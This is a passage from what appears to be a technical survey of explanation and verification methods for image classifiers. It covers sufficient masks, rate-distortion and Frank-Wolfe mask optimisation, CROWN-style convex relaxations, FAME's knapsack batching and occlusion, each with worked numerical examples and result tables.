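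Suppose the three pixels lie in a row, the noise has variance 1, and sampling gives the raw estimate (0.3, 0.2, 1.0). The constraint then lets the mismatch at either end differ from the average mismatch by at most L. With L = 0.1, the flattest permitted map is (0.3, 0.3, 0.9). This removes the false jump between pixels 1 and 2, but it also shrinks the real jump between pixels 2 and 3 from 0.8 to 0.6, below its true value of 0.76. The program determines the map only up to a constant added to every pixel, chosen here to keep the raw average of 0.5.

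*New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) gives a separate reason to prefer contiguous regions. With a linear classifier, a mask can often justify the wrong class by selecting scattered pixels that favour it. If the pixels form a row and the mask must be a single, long enough interval, the paper finds that such an interval exists for the predicted class but not for the other class.

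### How many samples, and what they guarantee

Luo and colleagues' main theorem bounds the squared distance between the LEG-TV map and the true LEG, apart from the constant. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − ε and is proportional to √(s·log(p/ε)/n), with a factor in front that also grows with p. Here p is the number of pixels and s is the number of pairs of neighbouring pixels between which the true map jumps. Ignoring logarithms, the method needs on the order of s√p classifier runs.

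On a 28-by-28 grid where only one 7-by-7 square matters, s is 28 and s√p is 784. If 100 isolated pixels matter instead, s is 400 and s√p is 11,200. Both values of s√p are multiplied by an unstated constant, so they are useful for comparison but not as sample sizes.

Two choices weaken the link between the theorem and the published maps. First, Luo and colleagues derive a noise covariance under which neighbouring pixels tend to move in opposite directions. The noisy images then have sharp edges, and fewer samples are needed to find the borders of a region. They acknowledge that the new noise also changes the quantity being estimated, because the LEG depends on the covariance. Second, the theorem's value of L was often too conservative, so for their demonstrations they set L to 10% or 30% of the value at which the whole map goes flat.

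Luo and colleagues tested the method on VGG-19, a large image network, with 500 ImageNet photographs. The features were 8-by-8-pixel patches, and every black-box method had 6,000 classifier runs. The rival methods included LIME and KernelSHAP, which fit a linear model to the scores of images with some segments hidden; C-Shapley, which approximates Shapley values, a way of dividing credit from game theory; and Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal gradients. For each map, they hid the most important parts first and recorded how much of the image was hidden when the predicted class changed. A smaller amount indicates a better map.

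| Method | Brightness shifted by 100 | Black | Mean colour | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEG | 16.3% | 6.2% | 11.8% | 6.9% |
| LEG-TV | 17.0% | 5.6% | 11.6% | 6.8% |
| KernelSHAP | 25.1% | 5.9% | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| LIME | 26.9% | 11.1% | 16.1% | 8.4% |
| C-Shapley | 38.0% | 10.1% | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 31.8% | 8.6% | 11.5% | 8.9% |

LEG and LEG-TV are clearly ahead only when the hidden parts change in brightness. KernelSHAP does better when they are filled with the mean colour, and the top three methods are close when they are filled with black or noise. LEG and LEG-TV never differ by more than 0.7 points, which is within sampling error, so the linear program added little to the plain average on this test. The argument for it rests on the cleaner maps and the theorem.

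A second experiment tested whether the maps depend on the classifier. Luo and colleagues replaced VGG-19's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. The LEG-TV map began to lose its pattern after the first or second replacement and was blank or pure noise by the end.

None of this makes the resulting mask sufficient. In the three-pixel example, even a perfect estimate of the LEG, (0, 0, 1), gives the mask {3}, which fails when black replaces the other two pixels. More samples cannot help, because the LEG describes small changes around the image, while sufficiency concerns what happens when pixels are removed.

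### From a good fit to a sufficient set

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) show that a linear fit can provide information about sufficiency if it meets two extra conditions. Their inputs x are lists of d features, each +1 or −1. For an image, the features could be regions that are either shown or hidden, though their experiments include no images. The weights w of the linear fit are the explanation. The first condition is that at most k of the weights are nonzero. The second, which they call anchoring, is that w·x equals the classifier's output f(x) exactly at the input being explained.

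They measure two errors over random neighbours z of x, in which each feature flips independently with probability e^(−σ)/(1 + e^(−σ)), which is 50% at σ = 0 and 27% at σ = 1. The fidelity error is the average of (w·z − f(z))²/4 over all neighbours, an ordinary regression error that sampling can estimate. The relevance error is the average of (f(z) − f(x))²/4 over only the neighbours with w·z = w·x. Unless some weights cancel, these are the neighbours that agree with x on every feature in the explanation. For a classifier with outputs ±1, the relevance error is then the probability that the decision changes when the features in the explanation stay fixed and the others vary, so an error of at most 1 − δ means that the explanation is probabilistically sufficient at level δ.

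The link between the two errors takes a few lines to prove. Let A be the set of neighbours with w·z = w·x. Because of anchoring, w·z equals f(x) everywhere in A, so on A the two errors measure the same thing. The relevance error is therefore at most the fidelity error divided by the probability of A. That probability is at least the chance that none of the k features flips, which gives

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

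For k = 5 the factor is 32 at σ = 0, 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.3 at σ = 3.

Koriche and colleagues minimise the sampled fidelity error in two ways. A mixed-integer program finds the true optimum. Iterative hard thresholding, which is faster, repeatedly takes a gradient step, keeps at most k weights and restores the anchoring condition. They compared the two on small neural networks trained on 16 tabular datasets, with ten inputs each, k = 5, σ = 1 and 5,000 samples. The errors agreed to three decimal places on 12 of the datasets. Thresholding took at most 0.14 seconds. Within its two-minute limit, the exact solver proved optimality on every input with up to 69 features, but on only two of the 60 inputs with 149 or more.

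On the eight classification datasets, the exact solver's fidelity errors were between 0.106 and 0.227. Multiplying these by 4.8 gives upper bounds on the chance of a changed decision that range from about 0.5 to more than 1, so they guarantee almost nothing. The measured relevance errors were much lower than these bounds, from 0.007 to 0.225. LIME, which does not enforce anchoring, had a higher relevance error than the exact solver on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other, even though it often fitted the neighbours better. The two conditions therefore seem to help, but for classifiers the evidence comes from the measured errors rather than the bound.

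### Rate-distortion explanation

Another group of methods treats the mask itself as the unknown. Macdonald and colleagues (2019) borrow the idea from lossy compression. A sender transmits a limited number of pixels, and the receiver fills in the rest at random. The best pixels to send are those that keep the classifier's score closest to the original. The rate is the number of pixels sent, and the distortion is the expected squared change in the score. The ideal is the smallest set of pixels that keeps the distortion below some limit.

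If a classifier outputs only 0 or 1, the distortion is the chance that the output changes, and a limit on it is probabilistic sufficiency. With real-valued scores, if a score must move by at least m to change the decision, the chance of a change is at most the distortion divided by m². This bound fails with more than two classes, because the method tracks only the predicted class's score, and another class's score can rise above it even when the predicted class's score doesn't change.

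Searching through all sets of pixels is impractical, and Macdonald and colleagues prove that even approximating the smallest set is hard in the worst case. They relax the choice to a continuous mask s, so the classifier receives the blend

y = s⊙x + (1 − s)⊙n

where n is a random image. The set's size becomes the sum of the mask values s_i, written ‖s‖₁, and the problem becomes

minimise D(s) + λ‖s‖₁ with every s_i between 0 and 1

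where D(s) = E[(f(x) − f(y))²] and λ is the price of a pixel. Masks found by gradient descent on blurred images come from objectives of the same kind.

### Passing averages through the network

Every gradient step needs the distortion, and estimating it by sampling may take many runs of the network. Macdonald and colleagues use the fact that the distortion depends on only two numbers, the mean and the variance of the output:

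D(s) = (f(x) − E[f(y)])² + Var[f(y)]

They compute both approximately in a single pass, by a technique called assumed density filtering. At the input, the mean is s⊙x + (1 − s)⊙E[n], and the covariance is that of n with each pixel scaled by 1 − s_i. A layer of weights W and constants b turns a mean μ into Wμ + b and a covariance C into WCWᵀ, with no error. The ReLU is where the approximation enters. The method treats its input as Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, for which the output satisfies

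E[ReLU] = σ·φ(μ/σ) + μ·F(μ/σ)

E[ReLU²] = μσ·φ(μ/σ) + (μ² + σ²)·F(μ/σ)

where φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution and F is the area under it to the left. The method then treats the output as Gaussian as well, with this mean and variance, and goes on to the next layer.

In the three-pixel example, if the mask keeps pixels 1 and 3 and pixel 2 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the ReLU's input is 0 or −1. Its output is therefore always 0, and so is the true distortion. The Gaussian with the same mean (−0.5) and standard deviation (0.5) has 16% of its probability above zero, so the method computes a distortion of 0.019 for a mask that is provably sufficient.

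Full covariance matrices are too large for most networks. Macdonald and colleagues either keep only the variances, which treats the units in a layer as uncorrelated, or approximate the covariance by a matrix of rank 30. On photographs, the low-rank version captured finer detail, such as the features of a dog's face.

They tested the method on 50 MNIST digits and 50 colour photographs from STL-10. The test starts from a random image, restores the original pixels in the order of importance each method assigns them, and records the distortion. On MNIST, the distortion fell fastest with their method. On STL-10, it did so only while few pixels had been restored, and other methods did better later. This fits the objective, which favours small masks and does not depend on the order of the remaining pixels.

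### Choosing the size in advance

The price λ is awkward to use, because nobody knows beforehand how many pixels a given price will buy. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, let the user set the size directly:

minimise D(s) subject to s_1 + … + s_n ≤ k and every s_i between 0 and 1

They solve it with the 1956 Frank-Wolfe algorithm. At the current mask, the algorithm computes the gradient of D, which measures how the distortion changes as each pixel's mask value increases slightly. It then minimises a linear approximation of D over all permitted masks. This linear program needs no solver, because its solution sets the pixels with the most negative gradients, up to k of them, to 1 and all others to 0. Finding these pixels takes little more than a partial sort. The algorithm then moves the mask part of the way towards this solution and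 repeats. The new mask is a weighted average of two permitted masks, so it is permitted too.

For the three-pixel image, with hidden pixels set to 0 or 1 at random and k = 2, the algorithm starts from the empty mask, where the gradient is (−0.75, −0.75, −1.25). Pixel 3 has the most negative entry and pixels 1 and 2 tie, so the linear step picks, say, {1, 3}. A full step moves to that mask, whose distortion is 0. On a real network the algorithm takes many partial steps, and the final mask is a weighted average of all the sets it has picked.

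This selection step has since become a standard routine. Besançon, Designolle and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Improved algorithms and novel applications of the FrankWolfe.jl library* as one of the building blocks of their software and cite choosing relevant pixels as one use.

### Why the answer is only local

The set of permitted masks is convex, so any blend of two permitted masks is also permitted. The distortion D is not convex, because it contains the network, which is not convex. If D were convex, every local minimum would be global, and the dual gap, which Frank-Wolfe computes at each step, would bound how far the current distortion is from the best possible one.

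The one-pixel classifier with score 0.75 − p + ReLU(2p − 1) shows how gradient descent on the mask can stop at a local minimum that is not the global one. Let the pixel be white (p = 1) and the replacement black, so that the blended pixel equals the mask value s. The score is 0.75 at s = 1, 0.25 at s = 0.5 and 0.75 again at s = 0, so the distortion is 0 at both ends and 0.25 in the middle. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.2, gradient descent from s = 0.6 stops at s = 0.9, where the objective value is 0.19. The minimum is 0, reached at s = 0, where the pixel is completely hidden.

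For the constrained problem, a dual gap of zero proves only that the mask is a stationary point. Macdonald and colleagues say so in the 2021 paper and treat their solutions as local. They report that larger values of k mostly add pixels without displacing those chosen earlier, which is some evidence that the solutions are not arbitrary but doesn't show how far they are from the optimum.

### Ordering all the pixels at once

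A mask computed for k = 100 may be a poor guide to the best 50 or 300 pixels. Macdonald and colleagues offer two remedies in the 2021 paper. The simpler one is to solve the problem for several values of k and average the masks, so that a pixel present in many solutions ranks high.

The other remedy optimises the ranking directly. A permutation matrix Π, which has a single 1 in each row and column, encodes an order of the pixels. If p_k is a list of k ones followed by zeros, then Πp_k is the mask of the first k pixels in that order. The aim is to minimise the average of D(Πp_k) over k from 1 to n − 1. There are too many orders to try them all, so the method also allows weighted averages of permutation matrices. These averages form the Birkhoff polytope, the set of matrices with non-negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to 1.

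Frank-Wolfe again needs only a linear program at each step. Here the program is the assignment problem, which matches pixels to ranks to minimise the linear objective, and the Hungarian algorithm solves it in time proportional to n³. To reduce computation, each step uses 40 randomly drawn values of k. The matrix still has n² entries, which is about 615,000 for an MNIST digit but 22.7 billion for an STL-10 photograph, whose 224 by 224 pixels have three colour values each. Macdonald and colleagues therefore ran the ordering method only on MNIST.

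They used the same networks and the same test as in 2019. These were the results:

- On MNIST, all the rate-distortion variants clearly beat LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and the other baselines, and the direct ordering did best overall. The masks for k = 150 looked the same after 50 steps as after 200.
- On STL-10, averaging over 15 sizes from 2,000 to 50,000 values beat the penalised method of 2019 at every size. Frank-Wolfe beat projected gradient descent, a more common algorithm, until about 40% of the values were in place, and the two were level after that.

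Projected gradient descent moves along the gradient and then projects the result back to the nearest permitted mask. When the constraint is a limit on the mask's sum, this projection also takes little compute, so Frank-Wolfe has no fundamental advantage there, though it produces better masks. No exact projection method is known for the Birkhoff polytope, so Frank-Wolfe is the practical choice.

### What rounding can lose

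A user who wants to know which pixels matter needs a binary mask, but all these programs return fractions. In the three-pixel example with k = 2 and random replacement, the mask (0.5, 0.5, 1) has a distortion of exactly 0, because half of pixel 1 and half of pixel 2 always add up to at least 1. This mask is an optimum of the relaxed problem, but thresholding it doesn't give a good binary mask. A threshold above 0.5 leaves only {3}, which fails in one filling out of four, and a lower threshold keeps all three pixels and exceeds the budget. Keeping the two highest values and breaking the tie at random works here, but there is no proof that it works in general.

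A relaxed mask can also have lower distortion than any binary mask of the same size. For k = 1, the best relaxed mask is (0.25, 0, 0.75), with a distortion of 0.219, while the best single-pixel mask has a distortion of 0.25. In a convex problem, 0.219 would be a lower bound on the distortion of any binary mask of that size. A local solution on a real network gives no such bound, since a better relaxed mask may exist elsewhere.

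The tests on MNIST and STL-10 partly address this worry because they restore whole pixels in order, and so evaluate binary masks. The masks had low distortion at the sizes for which Macdonald and colleagues had optimised them. But these results are averages over 50 images, so they don't guarantee low distortion for any single mask.

Relaxing the size limit can cause a bigger problem than a few ambiguous pixels. In one experiment, Koriche and colleagues replaced their limit of five nonzero weights with a limit on the sum of absolute weights, which makes the problem convex. The solutions had between 13 and about 1,413 nonzero weights. Their errors were valid lower bounds on the error achievable with five weights, but the solutions were useless as explanations without further selection.

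One response is to discourage fractional values during the optimisation. *EXP-CAM* (2025) adds the penalty m − m² for each mask value m, which is zero at 0 and 1 and largest at one half. This penalty is concave, so the problem loses any convexity it had. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) optimises a continuous mask with a prescribed average value and reports that the masks usually become nearly binary anyway.

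Checking the mask after rounding is safer. *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (2026) does this for the related problem of finding a small change to an image that corrects a wrong label. The method discards changes below a threshold and uses the largest threshold at which the label stays correct. A continuous mask can be checked in the same way, by adding pixels one at a time, highest value first, until the mask passes the chosen test of sufficiency.

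## The case for linear programs over the network

Distortion programs relax the mask and so lose the guarantee that it is sufficient. Other methods keep the mask binary and relax the network instead. They replace the classifier with a simpler description that allows every output the real network can produce, plus some that it cannot. As with the merged networks described earlier, a mask certified this way is sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

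The argument for this trade is that an unnecessary pixel only makes an explanation longer, whereas a missing one makes it false. The relaxed check also takes only polynomial time. Boumazouza and colleagues, who developed FAME, think incomplete verifiers that run on graphics cards are essential for explaining large networks.

### The triangle relaxation

As in the MILP encoding, let a ReLU have an input z between a negative bound l and a positive bound u, and an output y. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, proposed replacing y = max(0, z) with three inequalities:

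y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The first two constraints keep the output on or above the ReLU's graph, and the third keeps it on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together they enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. The MILP encoding gives the same triangle when its binary variable may take any value between 0 and 1.

To check a mask, one fixes the kept pixels and lets the others vary within their ranges. The pixel ranges, the weighted sums, the three inequalities per ReLU and the margin of the predicted class over a rival are all linear, so one linear program per rival class can find the smallest margin. If every minimum is positive, the mask is sufficient. A negative minimum does not prove that the mask is insufficient, because it may come from an output that the real network never produces.

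An example with two pixels shows the difference. Let each range from −1 to 1, let the image be (0, 0), and let the decision be "yes" when this score is positive:

score(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

The two ReLUs add up to at most 2, which they reach whenever x1 = 1. The true minimum score is therefore 0.5, and no pixel needs to be kept.

In the linear program, each ReLU's input ranges from −2 to 2, so the ceiling is y ≤ 1 + z/2. Adding the two ceilings gives y1 + y2 ≤ 2 + x1, which can reach 3, so the minimum score is −0.5. The program reaches this minimum at the image (1, 0), for instance, where it lets each ReLU output 1.5. Both ReLUs actually output 1 there, and the real score is 0.5.

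Fixing either pixel halves the range of both inputs and lowers the ceilings to y ≤ (z + 1)/2:

| Pixels kept | Range of each ReLU's input | Minimum in the linear program | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −2 to 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| {1} | −1 to 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| {2} | −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The program certifies both one-pixel masks but not the empty one. A deletion algorithm that relied on it would return one pixel too many.

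Splitting on the signs of both ReLU inputs restores the exact answer. If both are positive, the score is 2.5 − 2·x1. If only one is positive, the score is 2.5 − x1 − x2 or 2.5 − x1 + x2, depending on which. The minimum is 0.5 in each of these three cases, and the score is 2.5 when both ReLUs are off. Splitting on the first ReLU alone is not enough, because when that ReLU is on, the second ReLU's ceiling still allows a score of −0.5 at the image (1, 1).

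### Cheaper bounds, layer by layer

A polynomial-time method can still be slow. The triangles need bounds l and u for every hidden unit, and computing the tightest bounds means solving two linear programs per unit. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports that this took an average of 47 minutes per image on a digit network with nine layers of 200 units. DeepPoly, which avoids solving linear programs, took under six seconds.

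DeepPoly and the closely related CROWN, which *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced, keep only two lines per ReLU. The upper line is the triangle's ceiling, and the lower line is y ≥ αz for some slope α between 0 and 1. The calculation runs backwards from the output:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
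2. Replace each output that has a positive weight by its lower line, and each output that has a negative weight by its upper line. Neither replacement can raise the margin.
3. The result is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Repeat until only pixels remain.

The smallest value of a linear function of the pixels is easy to find by setting each pixel to whichever end of its range lowers the total. The same backward pass, started from a hidden unit instead of the margin, gives that unit's lower and upper bounds, l and u. The method therefore computes bounds one layer at a time, from the first layer to the output.

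In the two-pixel example, one pass gives score ≥ 0.5 − x1, which has a minimum of −0.5, the same bound the linear program gives. A cruder method that records only the range of each unit would let both ReLUs output 2 and give a bound of −1.5. The linear bound is tighter because it includes the effect of x2, which raises one ReLU's input as it lowers the other's.

The choice of α matters for ReLUs with positive weights. CROWN sets it to 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the two lines. For the earlier one-pixel classifier, 0.75 − p + ReLU(2p − 1), both choices give the same inconclusive bound as before, −0.25. With α = 1/2, the terms in p cancel and the bound is 0.25, the true minimum. A refinement called α-CROWN uses gradient methods to search for good values of α. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), it gives bounds competitive with those of the linear program and still runs efficiently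 on graphics cards. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues report in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) that methods in this family scale to networks with millions of units.

De Palma and colleagues use bounds of this kind inside FaVeX's branch-and-bound verifier.

### What it costs to free a pixel

One could run the deletion algorithm with CROWN in place of a complete verifier. FAME gets more out of each calculation, because it uses the coefficients of the linear bound as well as the final yes or no. For each rival class i of the predicted class c, CROWN supplies weights W and a constant w such that

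f_i(x′) − f_c(x′) ≤ W_i·x′ + w_i for every permitted image x′

Let b_i be the value of the right-hand side at the original image. It is normally negative, and the budget −b_i is how much the bound can rise before class i might overtake c. Let c_ij be the most that pixel j can raise the bound by moving within its range. If the pixel can move by ε in either direction, c_ij is ε times the absolute value of the pixel's weight.

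Because the bound is linear, the costs of several pixels add up. Boumazouza and colleagues define the batch certificate of a set A of pixels as

Φ(A) = max over i of (b_i + the sum of c_ij over all j in A)

If Φ(A) is at most zero, all the pixels in A can vary together without any rival overtaking the predicted class, and the remaining pixels form a sufficient mask. In the two-pixel example, the bound 0.5 − x1 gives a budget of 0.5. Freeing pixel 1 would use 1 and freeing pixel 2 would use 0, so FAME can free only pixel 2, and the mask is {1}.

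Separate checks on single pixels could not replace this certificate. In the three-pixel example, with the score x3 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) − 0.5 and an all-white image, pixels 1 and 2 are each harmless alone but not together, and separate yes-or-no checks would not detect this.

For this network, CROWN's bound is score ≥ x3 + (x1 + x2)/2 − 1.5. The budget is 0.5, and freeing pixels 1, 2 and 3 costs 0.5, 0.5 and 1 respectively. These costs show that the budget covers pixel 1 or pixel 2, but not both, and never pixel 3. The certificate leads to {2, 3} or {1, 3}, the two minimal masks. Either choice uses the whole budget, so the bound on the score falls to zero, but recomputing it with only that one pixel free raises it to 0.5.

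### Choosing the pixels as a knapsack problem

The best batch is the largest one that the certificate allows. With y_j = 1 if pixel j is freed and 0 if it is kept, the problem is

maximise the sum of all y_j

subject to the sum of c_ij·y_j being at most −b_i, for every rival class i

This is a knapsack problem, in which one packs as many items as possible within a limit. It is multidimensional because each rival class adds a limit. With two classes there is only one limit, and one can solve the problem by sorting the pixels by how much of the limit each uses, then freeing them from smallest to largest until the next one no longer fits. Since all pixels count equally, no other choice can free more.

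With ten classes there are nine limits, and a pixel that is cheap for one rival may be expensive for another. The problem is then NP-hard. Boumazouza and colleagues solve it exactly with a MILP solver for moderate sizes. The program has one binary variable per pixel and none for the ReLUs, so it is far smaller than an encoding of the whole network. For larger sizes they use a greedy rule that computes what share of each budget a pixel would use, takes the largest of these shares, and frees the pixel for which it is smallest. They give an example with three pixels and two rival classes:

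| Pixel | Cost for class 1 (budget 10) | Cost for class 2 (budget 20) | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

The rule frees pixel 3 and then pixel 1. Pixel 2 no longer fits, because it would bring the total for class 1 to 12. Two pixels is the most that can be freed here, but in other cases the rule can free fewer than the maximum. Suppose both budgets are 10 and three pixels use (5, 5), (6, 0) and (0, 6). The rule frees the first pixel, and then neither of the others fits, although those two would fit together without it. In the paper's experiments the shortfall was small, averaging about nine pixels or fewer in a single round.

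### Repeating with fewer pixels in play

A loose bound limits how many pixels the knapsack can free. If every pixel may vary, the bound on a real network can be so loose that b_i is positive even at the original image. The budget is then negative, and FAME cannot free any pixels.

FAME avoids this by computing bounds over only the images that differ from the original in at most m pixels. This tightens the bounds but limits each batch to m pixels. With m = 1 in the two-pixel example, each ReLU's input stays between −1 and 1, and the bound becomes 1.5 − x1. The two pixels can still lower the bound by at most 1 and 0 respectively, so both would fit within the budget of 1.5. But FAME may free only one of them, because it computed the bound for images with at most one changed pixel.

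The algorithm tries every m from 1 up to the number of remaining pixels and frees the largest batch it finds. It then computes new bounds for images in which all the freed pixels and at most m others may change, and repeats the process until it can free no more batches. Finally, it tests the remaining pixels with VeriX+'s halving procedure, using CROWN instead of a complete verifier. On a small convolutional network for classifying digits, repeating the rounds shrank the average mask from 190 pixels to 122.

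Apart from that final step, FAME does not need the pixels ranked in advance, because it recomputes the costs from the network in every round.

In the two-pixel example, the first round frees pixel 2 without using any of the budget. In the second round, all images are permitted again and the budget is 0.5, but freeing pixel 1 would use 1, so FAME stops with the mask {1}.

### How far the mask is from minimal

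FAME's final mask is minimal only relative to its bounds, meaning that CROWN cannot certify the removal of any further pixel. To find out how many pixels are really unnecessary, Boumazouza and colleagues first use adversarial attacks, which search for an image that changes the decision. Each attack varies one pixel of the mask together with all the freed pixels. If it succeeds, that pixel must stay in the mask as long as the freed pixels remain free. As in the deletion algorithm, the counterexample stays valid when more pixels are freed, so these tests can run in parallel and FAME can fix all the identified pixels at once.

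Pixels for which the attack fails may still be removable, so their number is an upper bound on how many more can be removed. VeriX+ with a complete verifier can then determine which of them to remove, leaving a minimal mask. In the two-pixel example, no attack on pixel 1 can succeed, so a complete verifier would remove it.

The upper bound can be very pessimistic. On a small fully connected digit network, the attacks left an average of 44 pixels undecided, but the exact step shrank the average mask by less than one pixel. On the convolutional network, the attacks left an average of 104 pixels undecided, and the exact step shrank the average mask by about nine. These comparisons are possible only where a complete verifier can finish. For a deeper residual network, Boumazouza and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the looseness of CROWN's bounds, and they expect α-CROWN to narrow it.

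### The limit of relaxing one unit at a time

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that CROWN, DeepPoly and many related methods are quick approximate ways of solving the triangle linear program or its dual. Better slopes can therefore improve their bounds, but never beyond the bound from the program itself. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

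The experiments solved the full program, including the linear programs for every hidden unit, and took more than 22 CPU-years. The table shows results for digit networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. An image counts as a failure if the network misclassifies it or if the method cannot rule out a changed decision within the radius. The attack column gives the share of images for which an attack found an error, so the true failure rate lies between that figure and the exact solver's.

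| Training | Radius | Attack finds an error | Exact solver, one-hour limit | Triangle linear program | Fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| on adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.9% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| to be certifiable | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the first two networks, solving the linear program exactly closes only a small part of the gap between the fast bounds and the exact answer. For the third network, which was trained with a relaxation of the same kind, even the fast bounds come close to the exact answer. How close a relaxation comes to the exact answer therefore depends heavily on how the network was trained.

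These figures matter for masks because certifying an image with every pixel free is the same as certifying that the empty mask is sufficient. Whenever the relaxation fails to certify a robust image, the resulting mask contains unnecessary pixels.

### Tighter relaxations

The triangle relaxation does not account for the inputs that produce z. Anderson and colleagues fixed the same weakness in the MILP encoding by adding inequalities, and Tjandraatmadja and colleagues derive the corresponding inequalities for linear programs and CROWN-type bounds. In the two-pixel example, these include y1 ≤ 1 + x2 and y2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding them gives y1 + y2 ≤ 2, which raises the lower bound on the score from −0.5 to the exact value of 0.5 and certifies the empty mask.

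A unit can have exponentially many such inequalities, but finding the one that a given solution violates most takes only linear time. The method therefore adds them as needed. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested it on the first 1,000 digits of the test set, leaving out misclassified ones:

| Method | Images verified, six layers of 100 units | Seconds per image | Images verified, larger convolutional network | Seconds per image |
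|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 0.7 | 652 | 7.4 |
| DeepPoly with the new inequalities | 279 | 8.7 | 691 | 16.3 |
| Triangle linear program | 201 | 50.5 | 743 | 24.9 |
| Linear program with the new inequalities | 429 | 136.7 | 771 | 102.0 |
| Images on which no attack succeeded | 842 | – | 831 | – |

On the first network, the improved DeepPoly verifies more images than the triangle program in about a sixth of the time. Even the best method leaves half of the images that resisted attack unverified. The gap is much smaller on the second network, which had certified training. *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization* (Anh-Nguyen and Huchette, 2022) extends the approach to other piecewise linear units, including those of networks that store values in only a few bits.

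Another option is to relax several ReLUs of a layer jointly, as in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019). The two ReLUs in the example cannot both be large. A joint relaxation captures this with the constraint y1 + y2 ≤ 1 + x1, whereas the separate triangles give only y1 + y2 ≤ 2 + x1. With the joint constraint, FAME's budget would be 1.5, enough to free both pixels. Joint constraints take a lot of computation, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) applies them only to selected units.

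Semidefinite programs, which generalise linear ones, can also capture relations between units. *(DNN)²* (2026) uses a strengthened version whose bounds matched the exact MILP answer in 95% of its tests. However, Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit of semidefinite relaxations at about 10,000 units. They combine these relaxations with CROWN-type propagation to handle larger networks, for changes limited in total Euclidean size rather than pixel by pixel.

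No convex relaxation of this kind is exact for every network. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) finds that functions of a single input can be computed by suitably built networks that the relaxation bounds exactly. With two inputs, however, the triangle relaxation cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes the larger of the two numbers.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that joint relaxations also have a limit, even when they treat all the units of a layer together. In their example, a layer has two outputs, u1 and u2, which can take the values (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1). Any convex region that contains the first two points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1). The following layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. The true minimum is 1, but the relaxation includes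 (1, 1), where the value is 0.

Scaling up the weights can make this error arbitrarily large. Covering several layers at once does not eliminate the error in general, because for any fixed fraction of the layers less than all of them, the relaxation is inexact on some network. The verifier can restore exactness by splitting the images into cases and relaxing each case separately. Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the best joint relaxation needs no more cases than a single-unit one, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer, although each case takes more work to bound.

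## The case for masking heuristics

Every method so far that proves something about a mask needs the network's weights and an encoding or a bound for each kind of layer. Many people who want an explanation have no access to the weights. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* that networks in healthcare are often proprietary, and that such a network may return only the winning class.

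Masking heuristics are easy to adapt to new classifier designs because they only have to alter an image and run the classifier on it, though some also use gradients. In *Less is More*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) applied one method to convolutional networks, transformers and Mamba networks (a more recent architecture), and to sound recordings as well as images.

Practitioners also argue that anyone can test a heuristic mask by hiding everything outside it, running the classifier again and comparing the results. In a photograph of a clownfish, an older heuristic called HSIC-Attribution marked the fish neatly, but LanguageBind, a large model that matches images to text, did not respond to the fish as those pixels were revealed. The model did recognise the fish using the map by Chen and colleagues, which also covered some of the surroundings, although a person judging by eye might well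 have preferred the HSIC-Attribution map.

Such a test confirms only baseline sufficiency, and it cannot rule out a smaller mask.

### Hiding one patch at a time

The oldest method here is occlusion, which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published in 2014. It slides a plain patch over the image and records how far the score falls at each position. If P is the set of pixels under the patch, U the set of all pixels and b the replacement image, the patch gets the value

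a(P) = f(x) − f(m(U∖P, b))

where m(U∖P, b) is the image with only the patch replaced. A pixel's value is the average over the patches that covered it. The method takes one classifier run per position, plus one for the original image. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a patch 32 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time has 25 × 25 = 625 positions.

Occlusion fails when parts of an image can substitute for each other. In the three-pixel example, the score is x3 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) − 0.5 and the image is all white. Suppose the patch is a single black pixel. Hiding pixel 1 or pixel 2 leaves the other white, so the ReLU still outputs 0 and the score stays at 0.5. Hiding pixel 3 lowers the score to −0.5. The resulting map is (0, 0, 1), which credits only pixel 3, yet the mask {3} does not preserve the "yes" when pixels 1 and 2 are both black. A fourth pixel that the classifier ignored would also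 get 0, so the map does not distinguish pixels 1 and 2 from irrelevant ones.

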